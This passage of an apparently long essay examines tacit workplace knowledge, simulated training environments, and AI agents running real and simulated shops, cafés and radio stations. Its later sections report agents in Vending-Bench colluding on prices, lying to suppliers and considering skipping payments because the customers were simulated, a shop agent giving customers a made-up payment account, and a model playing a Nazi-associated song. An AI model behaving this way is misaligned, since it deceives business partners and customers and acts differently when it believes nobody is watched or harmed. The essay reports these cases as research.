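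But the builders often didn't know which details mattered. One said he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. An experienced visitor happened to notice that another laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer (how strongly it resists changes in current), which people had thought unimportant.

Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly. A simulator that treated the specification as a requirement would have rejected electrodes that worked.

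Collins himself later said that much of what the laser builders knew was relational, so the case doesn't prove that some knowledge can never be written down. By 1974 an American laboratory was trying to follow an unusually detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers. Even so, its staff began by telephoning the people who wrote it to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

### When is a delay worth having?

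A simulated company can approve a plan in a second. In a real company, the same plan may wait for a manager's signature, meet resistance from a department with other goals, and go to a lawyer worried about lawsuits. Some of this institutional friction only causes delay, but some of it carries information about the plan.

Suppose 10 of the kettle company's 100 new designs have a serious fault. One safety reviewer rejects 8 of the 10 faulty designs and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Another is too busy to look properly and rejects 17 at random. Both reject 17 designs, so if they take the same number of weeks, nobody can tell them apart from a record of dates and decisions. But only 2 of the 83 designs that the careful reviewer approves are faulty, compared with about 8 of the busy reviewer's 83. If a simulation leaves out the careful reviewer, eight more faulty designs go on sale, compared with about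 two more if it leaves out the busy one.

A programmer can copy the careful reviewer only if somebody knows what she looks for. If she checks whether the plastic softens in boiling water, the programmer can add that rule, but a rule she bases on how one supplier behaved ten years ago may exist only in her head. The company could still find out which reviewer is worth keeping by counting faults among the designs each approved, but a handle that loosens in its third year takes three years to show up in that count.

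The inventors of the TEA laser met resistance that gave them little useful information. Experts assured them, in writing and in person, that the principle couldn't possibly work, and a journal's referee rejected their first paper as not particularly interesting. Rivalry between laboratories also wasted time and money. Collins estimates that one laboratory would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 if others had shared what they knew about the electrodes.

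Limits on what staff may approve are often more useful. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave salespeople a realistic exercise in which a customer demanded a bigger discount than they were allowed to grant. Granting it could lead other customers to ask for the same, which is easier to see for the manager who has to approve the discount than for a salesperson trying to keep one customer. The manager's refusal may therefore be based on something the salesperson doesn't know.

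Many refusals combine useful knowledge with too much caution. A lawyer who won't let the kettle company call its kettle "unbreakable" may know how courts treat such claims. She may also be overcautious, because she will get the blame for a lawsuit but no credit for extra sales. A simulated lawyer with nothing to lose might be less cautious, and it would be hard to tell how much of the difference was an improvement. Agents that train without such checks may learn to skip the useful ones. Checks can also help agents directly. Anthropic found that procedures improved its model's performance in Project Vend, where the model ran a small shop.

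### A company built to hide its facts

Some of what a company's staff know is in its records, but where nobody would think to look. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether AI agents can find such facts. Their program generates a fictional company and imitates the company's software, including its sales database, help desk and recorded calls. The company in this test sells financial technology and has 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. Ordinary code generates all the data and works out the correct answers, so neither contains language-model errors.

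The agents did well when the question or a document stated every rule they needed. For example, one question was what percentage of large, medium and small customers have an open urgent support ticket. When they could run their own code, the four strongest of six models answered 22 to 25 of 27 such questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra answered 24 correctly with code but only 8 without it.

Gruenbaum and colleagues then added eight questions that depend on hidden facts, where the obvious record gives the wrong answer and other data implies the right one. One question is what service credit, a discount for poor service, the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The contract record lists 0%. But on a call on 22 August 2024, the salesperson promised five percentage points for each calendar month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, starting with the first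 such month, up to 15 points in total. She said this was not in the contract paperwork yet.

To answer, an agent has to find this remark among the customer's 23 recorded calls and apply it to the help desk's records. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in December 2023 and in March, May and September 2024. Four months at five percentage points each come to 20%, so the 15% maximum applies. The credit runs for ten months, from December 2023 until the contract ends in September 2024. An answer counts as correct only if the percentage, starting month and number of months are all right.

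Each model ran in two programs, one that could run code and one that couldn't, which made 12 agents. Each agent tried each question three times.

| What the agent had to work out | Questions | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or fact that someone mentioned on a call | 4 | 54 of 144 |
| The method behind an old sales report | 1 | 12 of 36 |
| Which of two sales systems has the official figure | 1 | 7 of 36 |
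| Which renewal offer a customer signed | 1 | 1 of 36 |
| Which of two project plans is still in use | 1 | 0 of 36 |

The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 without code, got 18 of 24 attempts right. Claude Sonnet 5 had matched Fable on the questions with stated rules, with 25 of 27, but got only 6 of 24 here. Being able to run code no longer helped either of the two best models. An agent can use a script to search thousands of records quickly, but it still has to work out which of them the company relies on.

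Fable's six failures were all on the last two questions in the table. Nobody mentions the answers to these on a call, and no label marks the right record. The agent has to notice, for example, that only one of several renewal offers was still valid on the day the customer signed. The 12 agents tried each question three times, and only one of these 72 attempts succeeded. (The paper's abstract says 84 attempts.) The strongest agents made fewer requests for data on these questions (7 to 17 on average) than on the others (17 to 109), and they never declined to answer. They probably stopped searching once they found a plausible figure.

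Gruenbaum and colleagues work for Eon, the company that built the benchmark, and their results come from one generated company. They didn't test people, and an employee with access only to the same systems might fail the hardest questions too, so the scores don't show that agents are worse than a newcomer would be.

In another respect, the test was easier than real work. Every hidden fact left a trace in the data, because the program checks that the answer follows from what the agents can read. A real salesperson might have made the promise over lunch and left no record of it. The benchmark also treats the promise as binding. In a real company, someone would ask whether the salesperson had the authority to make it, and the answer might depend on whether managers had tolerated similar promises from her colleagues.

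### Can a model learn what nobody can state?

A strong reply to all this is that a learner with enough examples doesn't need a written rule. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts two earlier criticisms of AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early AI would fail because skill depends on having a body and being in a situation. Collins argued in 1990 that expert systems couldn't hold knowledge embedded in social practice. The programs they criticised relied on rules and symbols that people had to write down, which neural networks don't need. Nobody told AlphaZero how to judge a chess position, and Generalist's robots learned to fold boxes partly from recordings of people's hands.

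Office skills can spread in the same way. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant that learned from the conversations of a company's most successful workers and then made suggestions to the rest. The best workers didn't have to explain what they did. In a rollout involving more than 5,000 workers, productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most.

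A model may even be able to put such skills into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can find the patterns behind experts' decisions and write them out as steps for beginners. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* disagrees, arguing that the structure of some tacit knowledge makes it impossible to write down at any length. Even so, a network may still be able to learn from examples a skill that nobody can write down, and the paper's title refers to capabilities of this kind in language models.

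Collins still holds this view. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) draws on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a paper from the fringes of their field. They relied mostly on tacit knowledge from conversations within closed groups of experts, and language models learn from a different kind of source.

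That argument is partly about access, which is changing. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 American workers. Seventy per cent said their employer monitored their communications, 35% reported audio recording and 26% screen recording. If physicists' video calls became training data, a model could learn a lot about whom they take seriously. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) argues that software that remembers people's work with AI assistants can capture only relational knowledge, never bodily skill or what a whole community knows. He may be right that office software can't capture bodily skill, but Generalist's robots suggest that other kinds of recording can capture some of it.

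An organisation can record more and still miss what its staff rely on. Suppose an experienced support worker gives refunds to callers who sound as if they are about to leave, and most of them stay. Transcripts leave out tone of voice, so a model that uses only transcripts may give refunds to people who were never going to leave, a mistake like the shop's with its holiday discounts. Recording the sound would help, but only if the company realises that it matters.

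A community's standards can also change. A model trained on last year's conversations learns what physicists thought was worth reading last year. To stay current, it would need continuing feedback from the real community.

### Writing expertise down for machines

Many companies are trying a more direct method. They ask employees to turn what they know into *agent skills*, which are packages of instructions, examples and short programs that an AI agent can read when it does a similar task.

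*SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without instructions, which it calls skills. Skills written by people raised the agents' pass rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, depending on the agent. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with none. The models evidently lacked information that people could give them.

This advantage may not last. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. Agents using the improved skills passed 60.7% of the tasks in SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% with skills written by people and 45.5% with no skills. But the method gets feedback on these tasks because a program can check the results, which no program can do for a question like which discount would upset the other customers.

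The agent must also pick the right instructions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that much of the benefit disappeared when agents had to choose which skills to load, and that more was lost when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the useful ones. Era's agents had similar trouble choosing between records.

*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes what happens when an agent doesn't know a company's unwritten conventions. The agent breaks one, an engineer corrects it, and then it breaks another. Senior engineers spend a lot of time on such corrections, for new colleagues as well as for agents. Yahoo therefore recorded its procedures and rules as 87 skills. In an anonymous survey, 67 of its engineers estimated that these saved them 2.6 hours a week on average. This figure is only a rough guide, because Bakal works for Yahoo and people's estimates of their own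 time savings are often unreliable.

Other tools try to capture a particular person. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) presents a program that collects someone's documents, emails, chats and review comments. It looks for evidence of what the person can do, how they think about problems and how they deal with others, and writes this up as a skill that an agent can use. Users can correct the result. The program can work only with what the person wrote down, so it would capture little about a colleague who settled everything by telephone.

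### Why some people keep it to themselves

In China, someone released a tool to counter *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* within a week of its going viral, according to Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026). The tool, called anti-distillation.skill, replaces the real insights in an employee's documents with "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee keeps the insights privately. Another tool helps workers hand over routine procedures while holding back their judgement. A company that trains a model on such documents may not notice that anything is missing.

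Most failures to share knowledge probably have more ordinary causes. Sundaresan notes that employees are busy, don't know who could use what they know, and aren't prompted to share it. AI tools that record work as it happens could solve much of that, but they don't stop employees from deliberately withholding knowledge and may encourage them to do so.

Song and colleagues measured this with 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources. Each handled a realistic problem from their own occupation, explained their reasoning and discussed it with two simulated colleagues. A language model turned this into a draft skill, and the participants decided whether their organisation could reuse it. Of those who were told that other professionals would use the material, 30 of 31 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 who were told that AI systems would use it.

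Five people in the AI group worried about being replaced, compared with one in the other group. People in both groups feared that others would apply their advice out of context. Among those who agreed to AI reuse, 87% released their finished work but only 65% released their conversations, which often felt too personal. That difference could be due to chance, but conversations also contained half of Era's hidden facts.

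In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, more than 80% of workers said they had know-how, such as how to deal with clients, that their employer's documents didn't contain. Half the sample watched a two-minute video explaining that AI models can learn from records of their work. The others watched a similar video without that explanation. The explanation raised a measure of unwillingness to share knowledge by 35%. Workers were only stating their intentions, and the video had no statistically clear effect on whether they expected to work more slowly or avoid monitoring.

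Withholding can be rational, as a simplified version of their economic model shows. Suppose a kettle designer's work is worth $100,000 a year to the company, and bargaining gives her half of whatever the company would lose without her. She earns $50,000. If an AI system trained on her work could produce $60,000 of that value on its own, the company would lose only $40,000 without her, and her pay would fall to $20,000. If she reveals so little that the system can produce only $20,000, she earns $40,000. The company gets a worse AI system and, in the meantime, worse work from her. In some cases, under the model, the company would have been better off promising never to train on its workers' data.

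Seventy per cent of the workers who had seen the explanation wanted the right to sell their own data. Cullen and colleagues show that this right could leave workers worse off. If two designers know the same things, the company needs data from only one of them, so each has to sell cheaply. In their model, workers do better if they own the data together and bargain as a group, though the model leaves out disagreements within the group.

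Song and colleagues' participants said they would be more willing to share with AI systems if they got credit and could correct or withdraw their contributions later. But withdrawal may be hard to guarantee. Ekelhart and colleagues follow a support worker's correction of an AI system's answer. The company logs the correction, approves it as an example, trains a model on it, and builds that model into the next assistant. The company can delete the log entry, but it has no reliable way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

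Credit for sharing knowledge is easier to offer. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes an experiment that a large consulting firm began in July 2026, in which employees can train "AI coworkers" on their own knowledge. Half of them receive recognition and better chances of promotion for doing so. The trial runs until July 2027 and should give some idea of how far such rewards persuade employees to share what they would otherwise keep to themselves.

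## Do agents that succeed in simulated workplaces succeed in real ones?

An AI agent that has read everything a company's staff wrote down still needs practice using it. Few companies would let a beginner practise on real customers, so AI developers build simulated workplaces where an agent can make thousands of mistakes without losing real sales. How useful the resulting skills are in a real office depends on what the developers left out of the simulation.

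### A task, some tools and a grader

A simulated workplace for reinforcement learning has three main parts. Suppose the kettle company wants an agent to handle complaints. The *task* is a message from an invented customer whose kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The *tools* are imitations of the company's email, order database and payment system. The *grader* is a program that checks the database afterwards and gives 1 point if the right customer got the right refund exactly once, and 0 otherwise. The agent practises on many such tasks.

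Each part leaves something out. In the task, someone has already noticed and described the problem, which is often much of the work in a real office. The agent can use only the tools the builders imitated, so it can't check the other lids in the warehouse. The grader checks only what a program can check, so it may miss a rude reply, and it won't give credit for noticing that forty cracked lids mean something is wrong with the packaging. Even Era by Eon, whose builders hid facts in recorded calls, has one right answer to every question.

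Software work is the easiest to simulate because the agent can work on real problems in real code. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems that people reported in open-source projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before anyone fixed it. The agent then writes a change, and a program runs one set of tests to check that the problem is gone and another to check that everything else still works. Developers can build training tasks in the same way, but these simulations leave out the people who would have to maintain the code.

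### Four places where the copy can differ

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of AI agents are rediscovering the sim-to-real gap, which robotics researchers already know how to analyse. An agent may do worse in real use than in simulation because the two differ in what it observes, which actions it can take, what happens after each action (the *transition*), or what earns a reward.

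Real customers often don't write in the tidy English that simulated customers tend to use. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite tests in which agents received requests in several languages while the software expected English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in the details in the customer's language. At the kettle company, an agent might correctly order a replacement lid but enter its colour in Chinese, which the warehouse system would reject.

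The available tools can differ too. The simulation may have one refund tool, while the real company has three, including an obsolete one with a similar name. An agent that learned to pick tools by name could easily pick the obsolete one.

As an example of a transition, suppose every simulated payment goes through immediately, but the real payment system sometimes sends the money without confirming it in time. An agent that has never encountered this may retry a refund and pay the customer twice.

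The simulation gives an agent one point for a correct refund, however much work it takes. The real company pays for every request to the AI model, so an agent that spends $9 investigating a $5 refund leaves the company worse off. In tests that disturb agents' tools, changes of this kind do the most damage, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues.

One recommended fix is domain randomisation, which robot developers use to vary friction and lighting in simulations. An office simulator could add typing errors, duplicate tools, failed payments and hidden fees at random. This should help with those four problems, but it doesn't cover problems that developers haven't thought of.

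### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The best evidence on graders comes from a study by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. Four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change into the project or send it back, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

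The maintainers would have sent back roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. For this adjustment, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's score by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes approved would get 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

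Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. That makes the code harder to edit later, which a test can't detect.

METR does not conclude that agents can't pass review. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the comments and try again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Test scores seemed to be rising about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the evidence for this is weak. When only the best models of their time are included, the difference shrinks to about 4 points a year, with a wide margin of error.

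Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write a test to check one specific fix, so the test may reject a different fix that works. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked. Tests that are too lenient seem to be the bigger danger in training. If messy code never lowers an agent's score, more practice gives it no reason to write tidy code.

Good test scores are also weak evidence that an agent saves people time. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The developers may have lost time partly because they had to rewrite AI-generated code that looked finished.

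### When a language model plays the workplace

A software project comes with code that an agent can run. For most other work, somebody has to build a simulated workplace, so some developers use a language model to simulate the software. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far agents can rely on such a simulator.

Researchers recorded GPT-4o making 40,000 attempts at tasks in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and trained a small model on these recordings to predict the game's next response. Its predictions were exactly right more than 99% of the time. The best large model without this training, given three examples, was right 77% of the time. WebShop, an imitation shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, was harder to predict. With 70,000 recordings, the small model predicted the site's next response exactly 79%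 of the time.

The researchers then let agents carry out whole tasks in the simulator and replayed the same actions in the original program. They compared the two with a consistency ratio:

success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of agents using the original directly

The ratio was 0.96 (59.2%/61.5%) for the household game and 0.67 (20.1%/30.2%) for the shopping site, where a simulator based on a different small model reached 0.76.

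The ratio for the shopping site was low because the agents were choosing from search results that the simulator had invented. Even a model that has learned how a shopping site works can't work out what the shop has in stock. When each simulation began with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator didn't exaggerate the agents' success, since they completed 21.8% of tasks inside it and their actions completed 20.1% on the real site.

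*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) instead aims for simulators in which agents behave as they would in the original, with less emphasis on matching the original's text. On a similar measure for the shopping site, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.76 to 0.84, but GPT-5's rose only from 0.73 to 0.74.

These simulators were still useful for practice. Li and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 successful attempts from either the simulator or the original, and the agents performed about equally well. But the simulator of the shopping site had needed those 70,000 recordings. An agent can also consult a simulator before doing something it can't undo. When GPT-4o checked up to ten times whether a purchase would succeed before paying, its success rate on the shopping site rose from 29% to 35%.

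These results all measure how well one program copies another. WebShop is itself a simulated shop, where nobody receives or returns goods.

### A vending machine, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run nearly the same business in a simulator and in the real world. Its simulator, Vending-Bench, puts an agent in charge of a vending machine. According to Epoch AI, the agent in the second version has one simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and cope with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

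In 2025 Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic set up a real shop to see how well the simulated results would hold up in practice. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a messaging service. The customers were real, but the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

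The shop lost money in its first month or so. Staff talked the agent into discounts and free items. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, a novelty item, others wanted one too, and the agent sold the cubes at a loss. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

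An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The agent received plenty of real feedback but did not reliably learn from it. The people running the experiment learned from the feedback and redesigned the shop.

In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), newer models ran the business, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A second agent sold custom T-shirts and hats, and a third, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

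Anthropic thinks making the agent follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. The agent had to check a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer waits, but were more realistic. Anthropic wrote that "bureaucracy matters" because a checklist reminds staff of earlier mistakes.

The AI chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

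Nobody can tell how much any one change contributed. The models, tools, instructions and staffing all changed, with no clear boundary between the phases, and the customers had also grown tired of pestering the agent for discounts. The procedures probably helped, but there was no similar shop without them for comparison. Simulators are much better for isolating the effect of one change, because a developer could run the same simulated year a hundred times with the checklist and a hundred times without it, although the result would apply only to simulated customers.

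Other problems are hard to put into a simulator. An engineer at Anthropic asked the shop for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash enthusiastically proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher than $0.65, or receive it if the price was lower. At $0.80 a pound, for instance, the shop would have owed $60. Another employee then mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958 that bans such contracts, and the agent cancelled the plan.

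Claude had very probably read about this law in training, since it is a well-known oddity, but it didn't connect the law with the request. Similarly, the designers in von Hippel and Tyre's study knew about the solder paste but tested with tape. Vending-Bench could have exposed Claude's mistake only if its builders had thought to include a request involving onions.

Andon Labs has since run newer models in the simulator. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson reported in a 2026 talk, *Vending-Bench*, that Claude Opus 4.7 came first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. Two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable, did worse than Opus 4.7. Petersson suspected a fault in the benchmark until he read that Anthropic had removed a part of Opus 4.8's training that was meant to teach business skills. Stronger models have appeared since the talk. The simulated job is hard even for the top models. Andon Labs estimates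 that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, and Epoch AI says that the top models make only a small fraction of that.

The real machines improved quickly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven of them, with total sales of more than $14,000. Petersson says they hardly worked at first, worked fairly well about six months later, and eventually became too easy for the models to run. The company moved on to harder businesses.

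### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco with a starting budget of $100,000 and put Claude, under the name Luna, in charge. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the agent handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people greet customers and fill the shelves.

The store has lost money, but reports disagree about how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained after five, so someone may have confused the money lost with the money remaining. The smaller loss, just under $40,000, seems to leave out some costs. The store took in about $20,000, so it would have spent about $60,000 in total. Five months' rent comes to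 $37,500, which would leave about $22,500 for stock and three employees' wages. The AI model cost roughly another $20,000, about as much as the store's revenue.

Some of the agent's mistakes came from bad judgement, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and others came from forgetting. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, the agent wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. According to etailment, Andon Labs also had to step in several times because the agent overlooked employment law.

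Google's Gemini was the first model to run Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Andon Labs thinks the agent forgot earlier orders once they fell outside the text it could handle at once. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 under Gemini. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5.

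The café seemed to do better under GPT-5.5, but Petersson warns that the comparison is unfair, since Gemini had to deal with the rush of publicity at the opening. GPT-5.5 also made a mistake when Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. It analysed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. The café could test its hours by opening an hour earlier for a few weeks.

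The agent also stopped ordering fresh food because pastries were going to waste. By November the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). Waste fell, but people who came in for lunch walked out, a small example of Goodhart's law. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the AI often cost at least as much as the day's sales.

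The café's agent did well at arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff and getting a permit for outdoor seating. Like the tasks in a simulated office, each of these jobs has a clear end that a grader could check. Deciding how many pastries to order doesn't. The agent has to try a number, watch what customers do over several weeks and remember the result. The results of the two businesses don't show how agents compare with people, because plenty of new cafés with human managers lose money too.

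### Copying a real business at one moment

An agent running a simulated business may realise that it is in a simulation, which is usually not a problem in robot simulators. A slide from Petersson's talk shows that Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment in Vending-Bench because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In a version with several competing machines, agents fixed prices together and lied to suppliers about rival offers. They might do the same in a real market, or only when they think nobody can get hurt.

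A real business avoids this doubt, but each event happens only once. Andon Labs also runs radio stations with AI hosts. When a listener requested a song closely associated with Nazi marches, one host, which ran on Gemini, played it. This single incident showed that the failure was possible, but not how common it was.

Andon Labs therefore copied the station, with its whole history, and replayed the request in simulation 25 times for each of four models. Petersson reports that Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. Twenty-five trials are too few to show that these two models would always refuse, since a model that played the song 10% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of refusing 25 times in a row.

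Agents in such copies are much less likely to suspect a simulation, at least for the first few exchanges, because everything they remember really happened. The method works for much the same reason as starting the shopping simulator from real search results. After a few exchanges the agent is dealing with simulated people again, so a copy of the café could test how the agent answers a complaint but would not reliably predict next month's sales. Andon Labs knew to test this request only because a real listener had made it.

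## Could AI improving itself in a data centre do without the outside world?

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. If each model is better at this work than the last, progress could keep speeding up inside the company, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Some researchers expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. But a data centre has no customers, patients or voters, so an AI system that improved itself there would have to learn to run a café, for example, from simulations and old records.

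Tom Reed doubts that AI improving itself in a data centre could do without the outside world. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026, he accepts that AI may soon automate AI research and that superintelligence is possible, but denies that the first would quickly lead to the second. He expects an isolated system to keep getting better at the tests it can run, while its real abilities fall behind its scores.

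### From practice to deployment

Reed starts with the uneven abilities of AI models, which could outscore law graduates on the bar exam long before they could work as lawyers. He says this is because models get good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where one engineer typically spends a week on an environment that fixes one weakness in a leading model.

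Reed adds that AI companies lack the records a model would need to practise most kinds of work. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself, while other jobs mostly leave descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making up for the missing data on coding. He thinks most other skills lack data in the same way now.

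Reed argues that an obvious answer, improving sample efficiency so that a model learns more from each real observation, achieves nothing if there are no relevant observations.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't supply them. The first is that without ground truth, an AI system can't tell whether it is improving. He cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes automatic tests. The second reason, which is more speculative and comes from Hayek, is that some of the data appears only when people respond to something new. Reed concludes that broad superintelligence has to come through slow, expensive deployment. An AI company could build its own factories and put cameras on the workers, but that would also take time and money.

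Reed credits earlier versions of the argument to Herbie Bradley and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Bradley warned against treating an AI company as a black box cut off from the world. He also suggested that the tasks worth automating will change as AI spreads, which makes it hard to prepare for them from inside. In June 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would do many different jobs and learn from them. He now thinks that much more can happen inside the data centre.

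One of Reed's examples is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy using online guides, and his plans are useless within five minutes. This is good evidence that reading is a poor substitute for practice, but it doesn't show that the practice has to happen in the real world. The game has fixed rules, so a computer could play it against itself millions of times, although it would still have to learn how Reed's friends bargain.

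### Does practising one task help with others?

If skills transfer well, a model doesn't need to practise everything. In 2025 several prominent people thought skills transferred badly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Patel (2025) argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if companies' models were close to learning as people do, the companies would have little reason to build in skills through training on checkable tasks.

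Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed when Patel interviewed him in 2026. He said that models trained on checkable tasks already generalise a good deal beyond them, according to the blogger Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Zvi mostly agrees, but adds that models do less well on tasks unlike those in their training. Reed, who heard the same interview, thought Amodei offered only weak analogies with how earlier models generalised from text.

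There is evidence for both views. Claude did worse at Andon Labs' simulated vending business after Anthropic dropped some training in business skills, which suggests that these skills did not simply come with general ability. But Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. It can solve famous mathematical problems, though it still can't edit his videos.

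Patel's better argument is that methods developed for one task can work for others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They developed the methods behind reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those methods now help in many fields. Practising algebra may teach a model nothing about ordering pastries, but the same training method may work for that task if someone supplies the sales data.

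These examples were chosen with hindsight. Researchers learned that the transformer was general by trying it on other problems, and people remember it because it worked. Many other methods that did well on one test have presumably turned out to be useful for little else.

### How much can a learner get from what it has already seen?

Reed is right that nobody can learn from data that doesn't exist, but he hardly distinguishes it from data that AI companies haven't obtained. A retailer may have ten years of sales records that no AI company has seen. An AI company could buy those, but it couldn't buy past sales records for a kettle that nobody has made. For many questions between these extremes, the available data is somewhat relevant, and a better learner might get much more out of it than people do.

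Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In a world where the average person is much cleverer than in ours, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, the flickering stops. People work out that the pattern is a picture from a universe with different physics. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then, people have a good theory of how objects move in that universe. Hardly any time has passed for the aliens sending the pictures, who live far more slowly.

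Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very inefficient use of what he observed. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit on what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data, but thinks it is so far above human performance that it offers little reassurance.

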